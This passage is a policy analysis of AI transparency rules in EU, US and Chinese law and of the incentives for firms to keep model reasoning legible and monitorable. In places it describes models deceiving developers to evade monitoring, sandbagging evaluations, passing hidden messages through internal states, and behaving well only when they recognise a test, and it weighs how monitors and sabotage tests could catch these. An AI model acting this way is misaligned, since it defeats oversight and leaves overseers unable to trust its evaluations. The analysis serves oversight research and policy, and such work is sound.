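- **Testing.** The vendor or an outsider runs the network on sample applications and measures its errors.
- **Explanation.** Somebody tells a rejected applicant why she was rejected.
- **Readable internals.** The vendor shows which internal concepts the network uses and how they produce the ranking.

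A vendor can document and test a completely opaque network, and can also explain the network's decisions, at least if nobody checks whether the explanations are true. The law therefore ensures that a network's internals are readable only if it requires this directly.

Access for inspectors is a separate matter, because it ends concealment but not opacity.

### How transparent is "sufficiently transparent"?

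The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 13 of the amended Act requires such systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, bank or hospital.

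This ties transparency to a practical purpose. If 620 of 1,000 past applicants who scored about 70 did well in the job, the employer can read a 70 as roughly a 62% chance of success without knowing any of the network's concepts. The vendor's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A vendor whose network has no such ability could argue that this clause doesn't apply.

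*Article 14* of the same official text requires effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They can stop a network without being able to read its internals. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This safeguard doesn't require readable internals either, because two officers can compare faces without knowing how the network matched them.

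The best legal argument against opaque systems is that overseers must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Suppose the network marks down CVs made with one free template because several bad hires in the training data had used it. A reviewer who spends a minute on each rejected application would probably find some other weakness and uphold the rejection. A court might decide that oversight which can't catch such a fault isn't effective. But it could also accept better testing as the remedy, since comparing rejection rates by template would reveal the fault if someone thought to do it. Article 14 also limits these duties to what is "appropriate and proportionate" and refers to the interpretation tools that are available, without requiring vendors to build models on which those tools work well. So an opaque model can probably satisfy both articles.

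The documentation rules come a little closer to covering a model's internals. *Article 11* requires technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on sale, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, including the system's "general logic" and "the relevance of the different parameters". Here "parameters" probably means the main design settings and inputs, since a person who spent one second on each adjustable number in a model with 100 billion of them would need about 3,200 years. A vendor can describe those settings and inputs without understanding what the network has learned.

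Annex IV also requires the vendor to describe any trade-offs it made in choosing technical solutions to comply with the Act. A vendor that rejected a readable design because it was three points less accurate might have to record that decision. Regulators could then collect evidence of how much performance is lost by making systems readable, which companies have little reason to publish.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that help companies comply were late. According to a reference copy of the Act, *Article 13* will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Until the standards exist, vendors and regulators have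 no agreed technical test for "sufficiently transparent".

### Explaining one decision

In the European Commission's *Article 86*, the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. The right applies to decisions that are based on most kinds of listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person affected believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

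The employer might answer that the network's ranking decided who got an interview and that the applicant ranked low because she had little work experience. This describes the decision, but perhaps not what happened inside the network. The employer also depends on the vendor for information, and a vendor who can't read the network can't explain how it produced the ranking.

Commentators disagree about how much the right to an explanation in Article 86 will add. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the practical effect will be limited, because the right covers only some systems and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains a similar one. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right.

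The GDPR may be the more demanding of the two. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated assessment was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

The word "actually" rules out an explanation that merely sounds right. Yet the kind of explanation the court suggested works on an opaque model. Suppose the applicant scored 41 and needed 60. The employer changes her work experience from three years to six and reruns the network, but the score rises only to 43. It then removes a 14-month gap from her CV, and the score rises to 64. The employer has learned that the explanation based on her experience was wrong without examining the network's internals.

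Such reruns are much better than an untested explanation, but they show only the effects of the changes someone tries, not what the gap represents inside the network. Laws that require explanations therefore reward vendors more for testable explanations than for legible models. If the regulator never reruns the model, they reward the vendor who writes the most plausible text.

*Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to engineering for the AI Act, treats explainability techniques as a way to help meet Article 13's transparency requirement. The Act sets no accuracy standard for those techniques.

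### What Europe's Code says about reasoning

Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires their developers to document training, testing and evaluation results. According to the law firm Mishcon's *Article 55*, developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks. A reference copy dates *Article 55* to 2 August 2025. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, a threshold under review.

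Neither article mentions chains of thought or interpretability, but a code that helps developers comply with the articles does. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring hidden chains of thought as one way to watch a model after release. Developers should also give independent evaluators the chains of thought "if available". A developer whose model reasons in vectors wouldn't breach this provision, because it would have no text to hand over.

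Under the Code, developers should also report changes to the EU's AI Office, such as new architectures that greatly improve capability or a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans". OpenAI has signed the Code, so its report on Astra should probably have covered the fall in monitorability and any important change in design. The AI Office gets the full report, while the public gets at most a summary without commercial secrets. Regulators may therefore have known about Astra's architecture while outsiders were still arguing over a leak.

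Under the Code, developers should provide access for evaluations to activations (the model's internal numbers) and to chains of thought where appropriate. The Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers can show that an evaluation is sound by using reasoning traces that are legible and represent the model's "inner workings". This is the closest the Code comes to requiring readable internals, but it is one of many options, and developers can choose larger samples or more varied tests instead.

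The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its legal duties, which gives developers a reason to sign. But signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, and the Commission fines developers for breaking the Act, not the Code. Meta announced in 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

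### What inspectors may look at

The Commission has stronger powers over access than over design. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are insufficient or the office suspects a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the office may demand model weights, source code, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. Inspectors can get every level of access that the developer's employees have, and they can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what they look at.

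With this access, an inspector could change a feature and measure the effect, as researchers do. The regulation also forbids technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation. This rule concerns the access a developer provides, so it probably doesn't cover the model's design, though someone might argue that an unreadable architecture is itself a technical constraint.

The Commission may have difficulty finding suitable inspectors, because much of the relevant expertise belongs to people who work for AI developers or sell to them. When appointing outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers during at least the previous 12 months. Goodfire's work as an assessor for OpenAI doesn't automatically exclude the company.

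In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and opacity alone isn't an infringement.

### American states and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

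The law requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A developer that can read its model's reasoning is more likely to discover such deception and have to report it, so a less legible model may have fewer reported incidents even if it deceives its developer just as often.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and will take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that it happened.

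Another Californian bill, SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a larger role for auditors. State-approved private bodies would certify AI systems, giving their developers a defence against some lawsuits. This could reward legibility if the certifiers tested for it. But developers would choose their certifier, and might well choose the least demanding one.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies to explain their training data and the mechanisms of their algorithms when regulators ask during an inspection. An earlier Chinese regulation on recommendation algorithms encourages companies to make their rules for ranking and selecting content more transparent and understandable. Neither text clearly requires readable internals, because a company can describe an algorithm's mechanism by describing its architecture and training, much as under Annex IV.

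| Provision | Main duty | Level | Applies from | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical file on a high-risk system | Documentation | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Articles 13 and 14 | Usable output and human oversight | Documentation, with some explanation | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
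| EU Article 86 | Reasons for an individual decision | Explanation | In practice, probably December 2027 | National penalties |
| EU Article 53 | File on a general-purpose model | Documentation | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Article 55 | Evaluation and risk reduction | Testing | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed evaluations and reports | Testing, with attention to reasoning text | Voluntary since 2025 | None of its own |
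| California SB 53 | Safety framework and reports | Documentation | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and reports | Documentation | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's 2023 measures | Account of data and algorithms on request | Documentation | August 2023 | Warnings, orders, suspension |

The sanctions are maximums. For larger firms, the EU maximum is the higher of the two amounts. The date for Article 86 is an inference. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, people probably can't rely on it until the rules for those systems apply.

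### How testing rules affect competition

None of these laws requires a developer to choose a legible model over an opaque one that passes the same tests. Testing rules are neutral in their wording, but they can still reward legibility if it makes the tests easier to pass.

The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for errors in a developer's evaluations. Suppose a developer sets its limit for some dangerous ability at 70 points, and its model scores 60. If evaluators can read the model's reasoning and see that it didn't deliberately underperform, they might add 5 points for possible error. If they can't tell, they might add 15. The legible model stays under the limit at 65, while the opaque one exceeds it at 75 and needs more safeguards before release. The Code doesn't prescribe this calculation, but a regulator could require something like it.

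Incident reporting creates a similar incentive. A signatory must give the AI Office a root cause analysis of a serious incident, covering the model's outputs and what contributed to them. This analysis is easier when the model has a readable chain of thought. However, a signatory that doesn't yet know the cause can say so in its report, so an opaque model makes the investigation harder without making the report unlawful.

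The Code also sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the assessed model on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and have no known architectural difference that would foreseeably increase the risk. Adding recurrent depth might therefore disqualify a cheap model. A new flagship would rarely qualify even without it, because developers release flagships to get higher scores.

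Critics often object that such rules protect large firms. If a thorough inspection of a model's internals cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for a start-up with $50 million. California avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, for which the same inspection would cost less than 1% of revenue. The EU's threshold depends on computation, so it can cover a small company with a large model, although the EU allows smaller firms simpler documentation. A start-up that sells legible models could gain from a strict rule, because its larger rivals would have to redesign theirs.

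### Limiting hidden reasoning directly

Some critics of GPT-6 Astra treated reasoning through repeated layers as a red line. A legislator could make that limit numerical by capping opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between human-readable steps. A cap of 100,000 by the Redwood measure would allow a good deal of looping, since the 24-layer example model could run its layers ten times per token. It would rule out long reasoning in vectors, such as 1,000 Coconut steps.

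Such a cap would be unusually easy to enforce, because a regulator could check the depth from a description of the architecture, which signatories of the EU's Code already have to provide on request. The cap would limit a model's internals, but enforcing it would take roughly as much work as enforcing a documentation rule.

But a model could stay under the cap and still write gibberish. The law would also have to specify exactly how to calculate depth, because Google's and Redwood's methods give different results for the same model.

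The objection about large firms applies here to training text rather than to calculating the depth, which costs almost nothing. A developer that gives up vector feedback may need more text to compensate, and a large firm is more likely to have it.

A regulator could instead set a standard for monitoring and let developers choose the design. For example, independent testers could plant 200 attempts at sabotage and require the developer's monitors to catch at least 95%. If the monitors caught exactly 190, the uncertainty would be about 3 percentage points either way, so a reliable test would need more attempts. Astra might pass if the monitors could see its actions as well as its reasoning. This rule would reward developers for making a model easier to monitor, even if nobody could read its internal concepts. Testers would have to keep changing the attempts, because a model that recognised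 them could behave well only during the test.

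## Why competing firms may invest too little in legibility

No current law requires developers to choose legible designs, so firms will mostly pay for legibility when they expect to gain from it themselves. But some of the gains go to their rivals, and a firm that ignores those gains will spend too little. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes this as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if developers kept monitorable designs, but each developer might give them up for fear of being outcompeted.

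### What rivals get for free

Only some parts of legibility are public goods. Street lighting is a standard example of a public good, because one person's use of the light leaves just as much for everyone else, and the town can't switch it off for people who don't pay.

A firm that publishes an interpretability method can't stop its rivals from using it. Once Anthropic has described how to train a sparse autoencoder, for example, any rival can train one. But if the vendor of a loan model finds out what a faulty feature does and repairs it, only that vendor's product improves.

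Tools that a firm doesn't publish lie in between. Several firms could share an inspection tool and refuse it to everyone else. Economists call such a tool a club good, because one member's use doesn't leave less for the others and members can exclude outsiders.

Preventing an accident can either help or hurt a firm's rivals. A serious accident at one firm can bring distrust and new rules for the whole industry, so a firm that prevents one protects its rivals too. But an accident can also send the firm's customers to those rivals. The shared benefit of prevention is probably largest for accidents so bad that the public blames AI in general.

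Readable reasoning can also help a firm's rivals, who can train their own models on it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, notes that obscuring part of the reasoning makes this harder. But a developer gets much of the same protection by hiding the text, as OpenAI did with o1.

### Five firms

Suppose five firms each decide whether to keep their models legible. Doing so costs a firm 8 and brings it 5 in easier debugging. It also brings each of the four rivals 2, in borrowed methods and avoided scandals. If $m$ rivals act, a firm's gain is

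$$2m + 5 - 8 \ \text{ if it acts,} \qquad 2m \ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

A firm that acts alone loses 3. If all five firms act, each gains 4 × 2 + 5 − 8 = 5, but a firm that abstains while the other four act gains 8. Abstaining is better by 3 whatever the others do, so if every firm considers only its own payoff, none acts and each gets 0 instead of 5.

Larger benefits to rivals don't change this. If each rival gained 10 instead of 2, every firm would get 37 when all five acted, but any one firm could get 40 by dropping out. The problem arises because acting costs a firm 8 and brings it only 5. It disappears if the cost falls below 5, the private benefit rises above 8, or someone pays firms more than 3 to act or fines them more than 3 for abstaining.

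Keeping outsiders out can also work. Suppose the shared benefit comes entirely from tools that firms can withhold. A club of $k$ members then gives each of them

$$5 + 2(k-1) - 8 = 2k - 5.$$

In a club of two, each member would lose 1, and in a club of three, each would gain 1. A firm that left a club of five would give up its gain of 5 and get nothing. The club therefore needs three founders, after which the other firms have a reason to join. However, it can't stop outsiders from benefiting when a scandal is avoided, and it may have trouble keeping its methods from them if researchers change jobs.

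Real firms also differ in how much they gain. If the largest firm gained 9 from its own debugging, it would invest even if nobody else did, and the other four would each gain 2 without investing. The industry would then have some legibility, but less than the firms would pay for jointly.

### Racing with a small lead

The example treats firms as separate businesses that happen to help each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a harsher situation, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything and may cause a catastrophe.

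Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's $s$ is the probability that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity.

Suppose two teams know that one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, and winning would then be worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

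$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of catastrophe. Raising the lead to 0.5 or lowering enmity to 0.2 would allow full precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions.

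Several of these assumptions don't fit legibility well. AI companies don't race for a single prize at present, and the second-best model still has customers. It is unclear how much speed a firm loses by keeping its models legible, since latent reasoning has given mixed results in small models, and inspecting a finished model doesn't slow it at all. Opacity raises the risk indirectly, by making a dangerous fault harder to notice, so its link to catastrophe is weaker than that of $s$. The assumptions also include no commercial reward for precautions, although a legible system is easier to debug.

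The assumption of a single prize could become more realistic. 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind its competitors. If a competitor's AI did all of its research, the same pause might put the company several months of progress behind, and the gap could keep growing. Small sacrifices for legibility would then be much riskier than they are now.

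### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield name five conditions that make competing firms more likely to cooperate on safety: firms trust each other to cooperate, gain a lot if everyone does, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by exploiting others who cooperate, and suffer if nobody cooperates.

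In the five-firm example, the joint gain is 5, the loss from investing alone is 3, and a firm that doesn't invest while the others do gets 3 more than it would by investing. Trust doesn't help if the firms decide only once, because a firm that is certain the others will invest still does better by not investing. But AI companies release models several times a year, so they can respond to each other.

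Suppose every firm acts until it discovers that another has abstained, and then stops for good. Let $\delta$ be how much a firm values a gain at the next release compared with the same gain now. Cooperating for ever is worth $5/(1-\delta)$. If rivals discover the cheating after $k$ releases, a cheat collects 8 each time until then and nothing afterwards, so cooperating pays when

$$\delta^k \ge \frac{3}{8}.$$

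With $\delta = 0.7$, cooperation survives if rivals notice a defection within two releases ($0.7^2 = 0.49$) but not if they need three ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). The threat to stop cooperating isn't entirely believable, because after one firm drops out the other four would still get 3 each by carrying on. Still, fast detection makes a large difference, and it is the condition legibility meets least well. Outsiders could argue for months about whether GPT-6 Astra loops its layers, and a rival deciding whether to copy the design knew little more.

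The harm from nobody cooperating would be severe if illegible systems caused a disaster, but developers disagree about how likely that is. A firm that thinks interpretability tools will soon replace readable text also won't fear losing the text very much.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have published safety policies to restrain themselves, but two of these policies make that restraint depend on competitors. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's 2025 update to its safety framework said the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

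Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model predicts something like this, since only a team with a large lead can take full precautions without falling behind.

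Neither change was about legibility. A conditional promise can be useful, because a firm that says it will keep its safeguards as long as others do gives them a reason to keep theirs. But the promise works only to the extent that firms can see what the others are doing and don't mistake ambiguous cases for cheating. OpenAI's clause concerns released systems and safeguards, which outsiders can partly test. A similar clause about legible designs would be easier to abuse, because a firm could invoke it by citing a leak about a rival's architecture that nobody could confirm.

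### Whether there was a norm, and whether it held

The usual evidence for a norm against opaque reasoning is a July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, who asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. A developer considering a new architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might weigh whether to go ahead and, if it released the model, document the decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

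This was careful advice rather than a commitment. Several authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their employers. They also warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods, and gave an example in which a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability.

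The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, came closer to stating a norm. In a 27 January 2026 brief, it recommended that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability offers similar insight. The preference held only "all else equal", and other considerations could override it. The Forum suggested that developers might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It didn't say what to do about a large improvement, where a competing firm would most want guidance.

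In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list norms around chain of thought among the highlights of their safety team's work at Google DeepMind. Their impression is that the team moved the field away from dismissing chains of thought as often unfaithful. This is the team's assessment of its own influence, but it fits the other evidence that researchers at several companies had come to care about keeping reasoning readable.

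So a norm existed, though it had no threshold, no penalty and no agreed way to tell when someone had broken it. It seems to have had some effect on Astra, since OpenAI's researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI also published its measurements of the fall in monitorability, as the 2025 paper had recommended. It didn't publish the architecture or explain how it had weighed the loss against the gain. OpenAI could answer that the recommendation to document a decision covered only designs whose reasoning can't be monitored, and that Astra's reasoning still can be.

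*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reasonably suggests that concern for reputation alone may not be enough to deter firms. The published decline drew considerable scrutiny, including from a US senator, and hurt OpenAI's reputation, but OpenAI released the model anyway. This was a single release, though, and we don't know which more opaque designs OpenAI or its rivals rejected because of the same norm.

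### Four remedies

The proposed remedies change different parts of the five-firm example. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends public funding, and Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends disclosure. Others want a shared standard. Legislators could also make developers liable for more of the harm they cause.

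| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main cost | How outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research funding | Lowers the cost of 8 | Taxpayers' money | Published methods and results | Firms can use the tools and still build opaque models |
| Disclosure of opaque serial depth | Reveals who abstains | Staff time and some trade secrets | Interviews with staff, whistleblowing | Misses text that has become unreadable in training |
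| Shared standard | Makes firms act together | Delayed or abandoned models | Independent tests, or a check of the design | Firms will dispute a result that blocks a finished model |
| Liability | Raises the cost of abstaining | Lawsuits and insurance | Evidence in court, after the harm | Harm may exceed what a firm can pay |

Public funding suits the part of legibility that is a public good. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that the American government make interpretability a strategic priority, a label meant for research that industry may neglect because it brings no quick return. The money could come as grants, prizes, tax credits or promises to buy working tools. If public research cut the cost of legibility from 8 to 4, all five firms would invest in it without any agreement.

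The memo also proposes that agencies prefer interpretable AI for high-stakes uses and count a lack of understanding against a bid. This would raise a firm's private benefit from interpretability rather than lower its cost. But agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which, according to the memo, is currently difficult to define. An agency using a flawed ranking would reward vendors for explanations that merely sound plausible.

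Disclosure would make cheating less attractive by helping others detect it sooner. Redwood Research wants companies to report roughly how opaque serial depth (the longest computation between readable steps) is distributed across their general-purpose models. The report would cover all such models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including unreleased prototypes, because a design is easier to drop early in research. Companies could state a model's depth as a multiple of some open model's depth, and outside evaluators could confirm it by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. Companies would also publish how they plan to trade off performance against monitorability.

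Under the proposal, companies would report more than one number because depth alone misses some risks. For example, the depth measure counts gibberish as readable text. Sheffield and colleagues also warn that a shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs may inherit some of its dangers, so companies should disclose such training. Agents could also exchange hidden messages by sharing parts of their cached internal numbers, which would add little depth. Redwood therefore suggests stress tests in which a red team trains a model to sabotage a task without revealing it in the text.

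The greater risk of disclosure is that it could show rivals what works. If the company with the best model reported ten times the usual depth, competitors might copy it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result about information is a weaker argument against disclosure, because the teams in their model learn about each other's capabilities, which AI companies already advertise.

A shared standard would help most if firms could agree on what it forbids. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on one after the Astra leak, and told him it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will, as Kahn reports. A forum discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, shows why the specifications are hard. (Neuralese is the forum's name for reasoning in vectors.)

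The opening post proposes a test based on outcomes. Companies would use a model internally only if it couldn't complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when someone tries hard to elicit that ability. The monitor could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. A developer could then adopt latent reasoning if it showed that its tools still worked well enough to catch sabotage. Having a model that reasons in writing wouldn't be enough to pass if the written reasoning had become useless for monitoring.

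One respondent in the same discussion prefers a rule about architecture, because the test would come after a company had spent heavily on a model, when its staff had strong reason to dispute the method and retraining would be extremely expensive. A new architecture might also make hidden reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next without a visible jump at first, so the evidence could arrive after the company had committed to it. The proposal's author answers that it is easier to stop a design with evidence of harm than without any. The respondent is more convincing about competition, because the pressure to release is greatest once the model exists. The respondent also suggests a combined rule that would limit the architecture first and test the result later.

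Liability can give firms a reason to invest in legibility without any agreement between them, but only up to what each firm can pay. Suppose an opaque model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a legible design would halve that chance. The design would prevent $50 million in expected harm. A firm with only $2 billion to lose would save $10 million in expected damages, so it wouldn't spend $30 million on the design. Compulsory insurance could close some of the gap. Developers would also have to be liable for faults they didn't know about, because otherwise they would benefit from not looking for them.

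How much of this is necessary depends on the legibility tax. Delaney and colleagues compare the developer's cost of preserving monitorability with the benefit to society, and use the comparison to choose between voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international treaties. They recommend that governments build the means of verification now, since it would be useful under any of the three. One of their co-authors, in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, is less sure about the policies. He thinks readable chains of thought are probably worth preserving but sees a real risk that the policies would backfire, and he wants researchers to find out how much more efficient latent reasoning would be.

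### Firms already pay for interpretability

In the five-firm example, a firm that pays for legibility spends more than it gets back. That may not be true of interpretability research. Anthropic has built a large research programme around it, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Google DeepMind has an interpretability team. These companies also publish many of their methods, even though rivals can use them. Publishing can help a company recruit researchers and reassure customers, so it may lose less from the spillover than the example suggests.

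Firms have private reasons to invest in legibility. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, understanding a model's decisions and reducing misuse among the uses of transparent reasoning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checks on whether people still understand research they hand over to AI agents. It argues that companies' leaders have their own incentive to keep that understanding, but warns that companies may weaken the audits step by step under competitive pressure. The paper is about automated research rather than model internals, but a developer faces much the same conflict over both.

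A company can spend heavily on interpretability and still spend too little, because some of the benefit goes to its rivals. Suppose a company's first interpretability team saves it $12 million a year, the second $7 million and the third $4 million. Each team costs $5 million and also saves rivals $3 million. The company will hire only two teams, because the third would save it less than the team costs, even though the total saving, including rivals', would be $7 million. Nobody has published reliable estimates of either saving, so it is unknown whether real companies are in this position.

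Research spending also doesn't show that a company will accept a less capable model. A firm can pay hundreds of researchers to study its models and still choose the more opaque of two architectures if it performs better. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, gives some reason for concern. It warns that the foundations of oversight are likely to erode, based partly on 25 interviews, including some at leading developers, held when companies were already investing in interpretability. The case for public money is therefore weaker than the five-firm example implies, at least for methods that help companies debug their own models, but the case for disclosure and shared limits on design is largely unaffected.
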